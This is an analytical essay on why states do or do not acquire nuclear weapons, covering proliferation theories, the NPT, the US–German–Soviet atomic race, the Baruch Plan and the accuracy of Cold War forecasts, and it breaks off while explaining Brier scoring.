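# Why states do or do not acquire dangerous technologies: the nuclear record and forecasts that rivals will inevitably catch up

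## The question and the competing explanations

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have them in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Many more could have built them. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Carl Robichaud (2023), in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, writes that two dozen keep some such capacity in reserve. He notes that other technologies the 1940s produced, including the jet engine, radar, the microwave oven and the electronic computer, spread more or less everywhere.

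Few informed people expected this. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, which was close to ordinary opinion at the time. Similar reasoning is now applied to artificial intelligence. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". For nuclear weapons, possibility was plainly not enough. Scholars of proliferation disagree about what else a state needs and which missing factor usually holds it back.

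### What it means to be able

How a bomb works became public knowledge early. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction, is harder to get. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the useful isotope, and an enrichment plant must raise that share very high for a weapon. Plutonium forms as a reactor burns uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, so a state that builds them for its power industry can complete most of the work needed for a weapon without anyone having decided to make one.

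A state is latent when it has the materials, facilities and skills to make a nuclear weapon but has no weapon. Some states are latent by accident, while others hedge, deliberately keeping the capacity so that they could build a weapon quickly if policy changed. Japan is the clearest documented case of hedging. In a secret 1969 report quoted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (Waltz 2000), its Foreign Ministry said that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons for the time being but would keep the "economic and technical potential" to produce them, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

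Because a state with a reactor is still far from having a bomb, researchers code nuclear programmes in three stages. A state explores when it studies the weapons option, pursues when it works towards a weapon, and acquires when it has one. The number of states counted depends heavily on the stage used. Nine countries currently have nuclear weapons, but by Robichaud's account a dozen seriously considered or pursued them from the 1950s on. Some scholars use "proliferation" for pursuit as well as acquisition. Sagan's later review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), warns that the lists of which states started and gave up programmes may be inaccurate or incomplete, as one would expect with secret programmes.

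The supply-side view holds that states get the bomb mainly when they are able to, and that other states' exports determine when that is. The Atoms for Peace programme lends this view some support. Under it, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities abroad to gain influence, and this trade sped up the spread of relevant skills. Two books that Robichaud cites, Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012), make versions of the argument. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues against them. Sagan's 2011 review concluded that scholars still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to weapons acquisition.

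Whatever the answer to that statistical question, the supply-side view has a problem with the thirty capable states. It can explain why a poor country without engineers has no bomb, but it is much less useful for explaining why West Germany or the Netherlands has none. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa also built the weapon with modest means, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Ability matters, but states that want the weapon badly enough develop some of that ability themselves, so an explanation also has to address why states want it.

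### Balance-of-power theory

The most influential explanation of why states want nuclear weapons comes from balance-of-power theory, also called neorealism and associated mainly with Waltz. It starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must see to its own survival. If a rival gains a large advantage in power, a state has a strong reason to restore the balance, because the rival's intentions may change even if they are good now. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a state facing a nuclear-armed rival needs some nuclear threat on its own side.

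It need not own the threat, however. Sagan's summary of the theory distinguishes strong states, which build their own arsenals, from weak ones, which look for a nuclear-armed ally. An ally's promise to defend a weaker state is a security guarantee, and when the promise extends to nuclear retaliation people call it a nuclear umbrella. A state can also add conventional forces, though the theory treats these as a poor substitute against a nuclear rival. (The threat need not be nuclear in the first place: Sagan suggests that the Israeli decision to build the bomb, and possibly the Pakistani one, may be the best examples of a defensive response to a conventional threat.)

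The security dilemma makes the theory sound like a forecast. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. In Waltz's example from East Asia around 2000, China made modest improvements to its inferior forces, Japan saw a threat and improved its airlift and sealift, and China then worried about Japan. With nuclear weapons, the reaction spreads from state to state, because a bomb built to counter one rival also threatens another state. Sagan quotes George Shultz, the American secretary of state in the 1980s, as saying that "proliferation begets proliferation."

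The theory's account of restraint is weakest where it relies on the nuclear umbrella. Allies know that a guarantor that retaliates on their behalf invites retaliation against its own cities. Waltz dates Western European doubts about the American promise to the 1950s and Japanese doubts to the 1970s. By Sagan's account, Waltz and John Mearsheimer, another leading neorealist, expected that after the Cold War, in a world of several great powers, American guarantees would look less and less reliable and more states would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1993 Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. Similar worries persist in Germany, where Marina Henke (2025), in *Germany's New Old Nuclear Dilemma*, sees West Germany's Cold War struggles over dependence on the United States returning in new forms.

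Waltz called it "a structural anomaly" for a state with the economy of a great power to choose not to become one, and he expected Japan's nuclear inhibitions to fade as the generation that remembered the war died. A quarter of a century later, Japan still has no bomb. By his own standards, this does not refute him. He says that his theory can predict what will happen better than when, that it does not lead one to expect states to balance always "or even usually", and that states may disregard the pressures on them if they are willing to accept the consequences.

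These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory much less useful for forecasting. Because it doesn't specify how long a state can resist the pressure or what the state must give up to do so, the theory is compatible with nine nuclear states and with thirty. The people who forecast dozens treated a theory about the pressure to acquire nuclear weapons as a prediction of when states would acquire them.

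### Sagan's three models

In his article, Sagan attacked the near-consensus that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet any other way, and abstain when they face no such threat. He called this the security model and presented two rival models. He used "model" loosely to mean an account of motives with its own characteristic kind of evidence.

Sagan accepts that the security model has good cases. Soviet scientists already had a programme when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Stalin reportedly demanded a weapon at once because "the balance has been destroyed". China faced possible American nuclear attack at the end of the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, and could not rely on its Soviet ally. But Sagan criticises how scholars establish such cases. They rely on statements by leaders, who have every reason to describe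 their choices as serving the nation. They also rely on timing, and tend to start from the decision and work backwards until they find the threat that "must" have caused it. They rarely fail to find one, since most states can point to some threat in most decades.

A fairer way to test the security model is to look for behaviour it rules out. If security drives the decision, a capable state whose rival has just tested a bomb should start a crash programme or seek a security guarantee. The work should begin after the threat appears. The armed forces should have a say in what the weapon is for, and states with similar threats and similar protection should behave alike.

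The security explanation fits France poorly. France began work on a bomb before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American economic pressure and Soviet nuclear threats forced it to abandon its intervention in Egypt, though that crisis is usually said to have convinced Paris that it needed one. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry authorised money for a prototype in May 1955. Britain already had the bomb in 1956 and still had to leave Egypt. West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and Sweden faced a Soviet threat at least as serious as the one France faced, and they too had reason to doubt American nuclear protection. Sagan counts all seven as nuclear-capable, but none has acquired the weapon.

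Sagan explains France by his norms model, under which states acquire or forgo weapons to show what kind of state they are. Governments of poor countries run national airlines at a loss because they think a modern state should have one. Similarly, in the 1950s the bomb was seen as a mark of a great power, and France, newly liberated and losing its empire, wanted to be a great power again. Explaining to President Eisenhower in 1959 why France would arm itself, Charles de Gaulle said, "A France without world responsibility would be unworthy of herself."

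This is good evidence, but it is less conclusive than it looks. In the same year, de Gaulle also asked Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk their own cities for Paris, a question that sums up the security model. Since he gave Eisenhower both reasons, we cannot tell from his words alone which one moved him. The comparison with France's neighbours is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's candour.

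If the norms model is right, states should seek the bomb when it brings prestige and give it up when it brings disgrace. Sagan thinks the change came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, after which acquiring the bomb made a state a pariah rather than a member of a prestigious club. A norm that holds only where power enforces it would count against the model. Sagan partly concedes this point, saying that the norm against the slave trade needed the British navy and that the norm against nuclear acquisition needed the strongest states, which backed it because it suited them. But he claims that the nuclear norm later constrained even those states.

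The remaining model is domestic politics. Three groups appear in the histories as supporters of the bomb: scientists and officials of the nuclear establishment, parts of the military, and politicians who expect it to win votes. In this account they act on their own initiative, talking up foreign threats, understating costs and looking for sponsors, so they want the weapon first and find a reason for it later. Evidence for the model would be a decision that a small circle took without the defence ministry when the government was weak at home, or a reversal that followed a change of government but no change in the threat. A broad consensus across parties and ministries that formed quickly after a rival's test would count against it. Sagan's main evidence is that India did not test until ten years after China's first test.

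The security and domestic models have both been used to explain the decisions of Argentina and Brazil, but the domestic model explains them better. Both states began programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced nuclear weapons, and in 1990 they jointly renounced such weapons. Followers of the security model say that the two had not fought each other since 1828 and came to see that neither was a real threat. That explains why they stopped only if something about the threat changed, and Sagan finds no such change. Britain, a nuclear power, had defeated Argentina in the Falklands war of 1982, which should have made Argentina want nuclear weapons more. The governments did change, and civilian leaders backed by banks and exporters shut down programmes that the military and the atomic bureaucracies had run as private domains.

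Sagan grants that the security model still fits the largest number of cases, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan, but he concludes that different cases have different causes. He is probably right, though some model will always fit if we can choose the best one after the fact. Sagan recognizes this problem. He says that nobody has a theory of when pro-bomb coalitions form and win, and he asks for comparative work on the conditions under which each cause operates. Until those conditions are known, his framework will be more useful for classifying past cases than for predicting new ones.

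### Coalitions that want open markets

Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, proposed one such condition. She argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) that ruling coalitions pursuing economic liberalisation are more likely than inward-looking and nationalist ones to accept regional nuclear restraints. Sagan borrowed this argument for Argentina and Brazil. Her book *Nuclear Logics*, which compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, extended the claim to nuclear choices in general.

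Solingen's explanation is based on how leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on growth from exports, foreign investment and imported technology stand to lose all of these if they build a bomb, because it would bring sanctions and suspicion. Leaders who rely on self-sufficiency, state enterprise and nationalism have less to lose abroad and can use the programme to build support at home. Solingen puts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the first group and most of the Middle Eastern cases in the second, with Egypt as an anomaly in its region.

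Her sharpest criticism of balance-of-power theory is a list. Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan are among the many states that, as Solingen writes in her *Author's Response* to reviewers of the book, faced conflict and military imbalance without an outside guarantee and built nothing. Nor does an umbrella settle the matter where there is one. American and Soviet commitments did not stop Britain, France, Pakistan or North Korea, and the lack of a superpower guarantee did not stop Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina or Brazil from turning back. So a guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. (It may still make restraint more likely, which is a weaker claim and one that her list leaves untouched.)

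Japan shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Solingen calls its abstention overdetermined, because the American alliance, the governing party's export strategy, popular revulsion at nuclear weapons and legal limits all favoured it. Her evidence against crediting the alliance alone is that Japan made its critical decisions in the 1970s, when the alliance was at its lowest point and President Nixon and other American officials signalled that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb and perhaps welcome it. Still, the alliance both protected Japan and freed it to concentrate on trade, and much the same was true of South Korea and Taiwan. A sceptic can fairly object that the coalition explanation works best in the same cases as the alliance explanation. Solingen replies that somebody first had to choose the alliance over self-reliance, and that domestic politics explains who did.

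She also applies her argument only to states that considered the bomb after 1968. It would work poorly for Britain or France, which traded with the world and still built arsenals. This weakens her argument less than it might seem, because an export-minded government avoids the bomb for fear that others will punish it for building one, and in the 1950s there was no general arrangement for doing so.

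### The treaty and the inspectors

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) changed this. States that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Everyone else who joined promised not to acquire weapons and to accept inspection, and in return received a right to civilian nuclear technology. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, but any of them can still leave with three months' notice by invoking its supreme national interests.

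The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a basic agreement, each state declares its nuclear materials and sites, and inspectors check the declaration, but a state that is cheating can leave things out. In the 1990s the agency learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in states that volunteer for it, about 140 when Robichaud wrote. The treaty also permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a member can get within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a bomb without breaking any rule.

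Robichaud compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out. Later additions strengthened it, including a 1974 "trigger list" of items that suppliers would export only under inspection, a suppliers' group to coordinate the rules, and sanctions backed by the threat of force. Membership has since grown to 191.

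Estimates of how much of the restraint the treaty caused depend on which model one holds. On the security model, each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but knows that it cannot be, so it will abstain if its neighbours do. Inspection assures it that they are abstaining, or at least gives warning if they are not, and the nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no real effect. On the domestic politics model, the treaty matters because officials and campaigners have careers and causes that now depend on it, and they can use it against supporters of the bomb in their own country. On the norms model, the disarmament promise matters a great deal, because other states stop feeling bound by a rule that powerful states visibly ignore.

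### Three factors

These explanations bear on different points along the road to a weapon, and it is easy to compare them badly. A small product helps to keep them apart. It is an organising device for setting cases side by side, not a published result or a fitted model:

*chance of acquiring by a given date = chance of being able × chance of deciding to, if able × chance of completing, if it decides*

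"Able" means the actor could have the technology by the date if it tried, with whatever help it could get. "Completing" covers anything that could stop the actor after it starts trying, including bad engineering, sanctions, bombing and a change of mind.

An inevitability forecast claims that an actor will get the technology whatever others decide. It treats an able state as almost certain to decide to build and almost certain to succeed, so it relies on evidence of ability alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thirty states are able to build nuclear weapons. If nine in ten of them decide to build, and nine in ten of those succeed, about twenty-four become nuclear states. If only two in ten decide to build and the success rate stays the same, five or six do. Reactors, physics and exports are the same in both cases, and only the share of states that decide to build differs.

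The supply-side view is mostly about whether a state is able to build a weapon, which export controls also affect. Balance-of-power theory, Sagan's models and Solingen's coalitions are all about whether it decides to. There is less theory, and more dispute, about whether a state that decides to build a weapon will finish. Waltz, quoted by Solingen, held that in half a century no country had managed to stop another that was determined to go nuclear, and Robichaud thinks that states willing to accept the sacrifices would succeed with time and luck. Iraq and Libya both tried and have no bomb, so whether Waltz's claim is true depends on what "determined" means. If a state counts as determined only when it succeeds, no case could disprove the claim.

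The factors also affect one another. A nuclear industry gives a state the ability to build a weapon, and it also produces scientists who lobby for building one. A state that wants the weapon enough will work to develop the ability, as Pakistan did. A government that expects sanctions or an air strike may never decide to start. One country's test can also raise the chance that the next one decides to build, and this link turned forecasts of a few more nuclear states into forecasts of dozens. Conversely, a state that can see its rival abstaining has less reason to build.

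## The United States, Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939–1949: the first atomic race

The security model should fit this case if it fits any. The physics of the bomb became public months before the Second World War began, and within ten years the two strongest states to emerge from the war both had the weapon. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that all five of the war's major powers (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union) tried to develop it. But only the United States, with Britain as its junior partner, expanded its program to industrial scale before the fighting ended. It did so largely because it feared a German bomb, though Germany never came close to building one.

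### The race with Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom and release energy, a process called fission. He published almost at once. Five years earlier, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worked out that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself if each reaction set off more than one other, and he had kept the idea secret because he saw its military use. He now urged his colleagues to keep their work secret too. A French team published anyway in March and April 1939, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

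The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein in August 1939 won President Roosevelt's support, but the American work then stalled for most of three years under a badly run committee with little money. The British moved faster. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need a pound or two of uranium-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. The British government set up the MAUD committee to pursue the idea, and in July 1941 the committee sent Washington an encouraging report. The head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Washington committed to the project only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the first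 three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, peaking at about 0.4 per cent of national income.

Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, they replied that they could build them in principle, but that the work would take a great deal of resources and would not succeed soon. In 1942 Army Ordnance therefore decided to keep the uranium research in the laboratory. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist who led the project, Werner Heisenberg, who was also sceptical. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats that meeting as the end of the idea of a German atomic bomb.

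The remaining German program was small. The Germans never achieved a chain reaction and had no method of enriching uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*, Heisenberg put the program's cost at about a thousandth of what the Americans spent. He also said German leaders expected an early end to the war, even in 1942, and forbade any major project that did not promise quick results. Yet the same leaders funded rockets on roughly the scale of the American bomb project, so a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation. They did not believe a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war.

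The Germans, who decided to stop, had a more realistic view of the cost than Britain's MAUD committee, whose wildly optimistic estimate helped persuade Washington to start. The committee thought that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much.

After the war, a different explanation took hold, that Heisenberg and his colleagues had not wanted to give Hitler a bomb. The Deutsches Museum traces part of its appeal to 1957, when eighteen prominent scientists, including Heisenberg, publicly refused to work on West German nuclear weapons. This made the claim that they had been reluctant during the war easier to believe. The historian Mark Walker (1990) rejected this explanation in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, arguing that the project was a genuine weapons programme and that its scientists knew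 what they were doing. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's later book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, writes that the scientists came "nowhere close" to a weapon and blames factors including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. A version of the reluctance story still has defenders, but Army Ordnance's decision is enough to explain the outcome, whether or not the scientists had moral objections.

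The United States spent almost all of the money for its bomb project after Germany had decided against a serious attempt. Given what was known in 1941, the project was not foolish, since even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with a bomb was a grave danger. It is harder to defend how little the Allies did to find out whether Germany was building one. Ord is puzzled that they hardly spied on the German project, though they went to great lengths to sabotage the plants that made heavy water for its reactors. American teams investigated only when they could follow the armies into Europe.

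### Why the Manhattan Project continued

By the end of 1944, at least some of the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, knew that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had come from Britain to help deter Hitler from using such a weapon. When he learned that the Germans had stopped, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would fail.

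Rotblat's colleagues gave various reasons for staying, which he recorded some forty years later in *Rotblat Account*. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Security officers confronted his superior with a file accusing Rotblat of spying, then forbade Rotblat to discuss his reason for leaving, so he couldn't argue the point with his colleagues.

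The officials had their own reasons for finishing the bomb. An invasion of Japan might kill far more people than the bomb would. A quick end to the war would also limit the Soviet share in the occupation. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. It is hard to imagine anyone starting the project in 1939 for any of these reasons, but each was enough to convince the people who held it to finish a weapon that was nearly ready.

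The security model has trouble here. If the threat of a German bomb caused the programme, the end of that threat should at least have led someone in authority to reconsider. One reply is that the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the threat. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. If Groves spoke for the government, security still explains the programme, but with a different enemy. Sagan complained that the model is flexible in this way.

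### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, but gave it low priority after the German invasion of 1941. By 1943 about twenty scientists and thirty support staff were working on it. Soviet espionage was much more advanced. In September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first heard of its contents. In March 1943 Moscow learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb, which offered a way to avoid enriching uranium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies provided 10,000 typed pages in total.

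Ord cites a common estimate that all this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The two-year figure depends mainly on Moscow learning about plutonium in 1943 instead of August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project. Groves supported its publication and thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Soviet readers compared its two editions and noticed that the second omitted a reference to reactor "poisoning", a problem that Groves had wanted to hide.

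For most of the war, Stalin's government knew much more than it acted on. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 led Stalin to commit fully to building a bomb, and he chose to copy the American process. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms. According to the programme's director, uranium seized in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. German specialists helped to process the uranium. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

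Stalin responded to Hiroshima as the security model predicts. Obstacles such as export controls and an Anglo-American attempt to buy up the world's uranium did not stop the Soviet Union, a determined great power, from catching up in four years.

It is a mistake to group the German and Soviet cases together as "the atomic race", because the United States had a real pursuer only from 1945. From 1942 to 1945 it was racing against a project that Germany had chosen to keep small, and in doing so it gave the Soviet Union both a reason to build the bomb and much of the design. The Soviet Union then took four years to repeat what the United States had shown to be possible. We can infer little from this about when it would have built a bomb without an American one to answer or copy.

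### Forecasts that came out too late

Hardly anyone in Washington expected the Soviet test so soon. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years, which was close. But from November 1945 Groves usually said it would take twenty. He thought Soviet industry was too primitive, and he was counting on the uranium purchases, which he claimed that December gave control of 97 per cent of world output. Because the purchases were secret, he didn't mention them, and he could win arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute President Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. The purchases could not have worked for long, because low-grade uranium ore is too common for anyone to control the supply.

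The CIA's forecasts were better than Groves's at first and then got worse. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted there would be one before 1953. The July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated these dates five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group, show that they were still forecasting mid-1953 three days before Truman announced the test that September.

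The main error concerned uranium. Relying on geological surveys from before the war, the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had too little usable ore, when in fact it was already mining deposits in the Urals. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes the evidence that should have corrected them. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium from its ore. The whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. At that rate the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw these figures and concluded that the known reserves could not support such a large project, and so they held to their dates. (Steury is less reliable on Germany, where he has Heisenberg on the verge of a bomb in 1945.)

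The analysts also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. If espionage saved one to two years, a Soviet programme without it would have tested in 1950 or 1951. The 1946 estimate included those years, so it was a decent forecast for a Soviet Union without spies. The later date of mid-1953 would still have been too late.

Balance-of-power theory can explain this case, but it was hard to judge how quickly a state that had decided to build a bomb could do so. The later forecasts of dozens of nuclear states were wrong about which states would decide to build one.

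### The Baruch Plan

One serious attempt to avoid a second race was made between Hiroshima and the Soviet test. In March 1946 consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, finished a plan for the State Department known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the officials who chaired the parent committee. They assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a state from cheating. A United Nations authority would therefore own all the raw material for nuclear fuel and would itself carry out every activity with a military use. Its plants would be spread across many countries so no one state could seize them all if the scheme collapsed. States could still run power stations, using fuel the authority had "denatured" by adding an isotope meant to spoil it for bombs. As soon as the plan became public, some scientists criticised it for relying on denaturing, which does not work.

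Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to negotiate, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

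Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. All states would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans would have had to disarm first, with little assurance about what the Soviets were doing, when the American army in Europe was much weaker than the Soviet one.

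The Soviet objection to the Baruch plan was just as strong. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should be free to go on making bombs for most of the process. Moscow also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any United Nations authority. Baruch nevertheless chose to fight mainly over the veto. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council. The plan won ten votes in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it effectively went no further.

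Zaidi and Dafoe don't think the scheme was workable even before Baruch changed it, and they call its failure "overdetermined". Like Baruch's plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report left giving up the American bombs until last and set no date for the United States to stop making them, so the main Soviet complaint would have remained without Baruch. Inspection was a deeper problem, because any system open enough to assure Washington that there was no secret programme would also have shown it where the Soviet plants were, and Washington had the bombs and the aircraft to attack them. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

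Gromyko was a participant speaking with hindsight, and Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. They can imagine success only if circumstances had been rather different, for instance if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or the two powers had been evenly matched. That seems right for the negotiations of 1946, but less clearly so for 1944, before Stalin had committed himself. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb and start talks, but Churchill refused. Ord observes that telling them would have risked little, given what Soviet spies already knew, though he leaves open whether it would have helped.

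A better forecast of the Soviet bomb might have made American officials more willing to bargain, since many of them saw no hurry to make a deal while they expected to keep their monopoly for years. But it would also have strengthened the case for a preventive strike to destroy the Soviet programme before it produced a weapon. Several generals favoured such a strike, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. The United States had thirteen bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have prompted a war.

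## Forecasts that nuclear weapons would spread to dozens of states

American analysts expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb years later than it did. After 1949, forecasters tried to predict which countries would be next, and most of them expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed about sixty years of these forecasts by American intelligence agencies and mostly Western experts. He found none that denied the weapons would keep spreading, and even the optimists hoped only to slow the spread.

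### The lists of 1957 to 1963

American agencies pooled their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. In 1957 their analysts thought that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce a weapon within ten years from their own resources, though Canada seemed the least inclined to. They expected Japan to start a programme in that time but not to rush it, and they put China in the lowest group. In 1960, after France's first test, they thought Sweden could have a weapon in seven or eight years and West Germany in six to eight. They now expected China to test one between 1962 and 1964. They also listed seven states, including Norway and Australia, that would soon be able to build a bomb but showed no interest in one.

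Outside experts were gloomier. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, scored countries on their industry and technology and concluded that twelve could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. Fourteen more were short of either trained people or money. The method overestimated how many states would become nuclear powers, and its top group included Belgium and East Germany. Yet Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all later built the bomb and make up a third of today's nuclear states, appear in none of the three groups as Yusuf gives them.

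Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in the same year that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons "once it has acquired the physical ability". This implied that every country able to build them would inevitably do so, but the claim was probably already false. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada, which had not built a bomb, had been able to since 1957.

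In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, sent President Kennedy a memorandum warning that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel, and thought many more might follow as the cost of a weapon fell to a half or a fifth of what it had been. He rated China's motivation to get the bomb as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other five as low or unclear. A month later Kennedy gave the press his figure of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s but did not mention McNamara's ratings. Yusuf thinks this omission heightened the fears of outside experts.

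The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), the next intelligence estimate, differs from McNamara's forecast in two ways, although Yusuf treats it as a repetition. Its eight capable states include Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa, and it separates what states could do from what the CIA thought they would do. After a decision to build, a first test would take Canada one to two years, Israel and Sweden two to three, India and West Germany four to five, and Italy and Japan five to six. But the CIA believed only China had started a weapons programme, and expected its first test in late 1964 or later. It also thought Israel would probably try for a weapon within several years unless outside pressure deterred it.

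The analysts thought it unlikely that Canada, Italy or Japan would decide to build nuclear weapons. They expected West Germany to keep to peaceful work for the next few years and thought Sweden might decide either way. India would probably not arm just because China tested a bomb, but would develop its civilian programme to the point where it could arm quickly. The analysts estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test. They expected politics and strategy to matter more than wealth or skill.

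This was a very good forecast. China tested in October 1964, and Israel had a weapon by about 1967. None of the other six had tested by June 1973, when the ten-year period ended. India tested eleven months later.

Yusuf attributes the exaggerated forecasts mainly to a failure to distinguish a country's capacity to build the bomb from its desire to. That criticism is fair to Healey, the National Planning Association and Kennedy's number, but not to the analysts of June 1963. Yusuf may also judge their timing too harshly. He says they predicted in 1963 that India would test in 1967 or 1968, which was six or seven years too early. He seems to have added to 1963 the four to five years that the CIA estimated India would need after deciding to build a bomb, but the CIA did not expect that decision soon.

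### Scoring McNamara's list

By McNamara's deadline of February 1973, two of his eight countries, China and Israel, had the bomb. India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never did.

The Brier score is a standard measure of forecast accuracy that, unlike a hit rate, takes into account how confident the forecaster was. For each country, we take the probability the forecaster gave that it would acquire nuclear weapons, subtract 1 if it did or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

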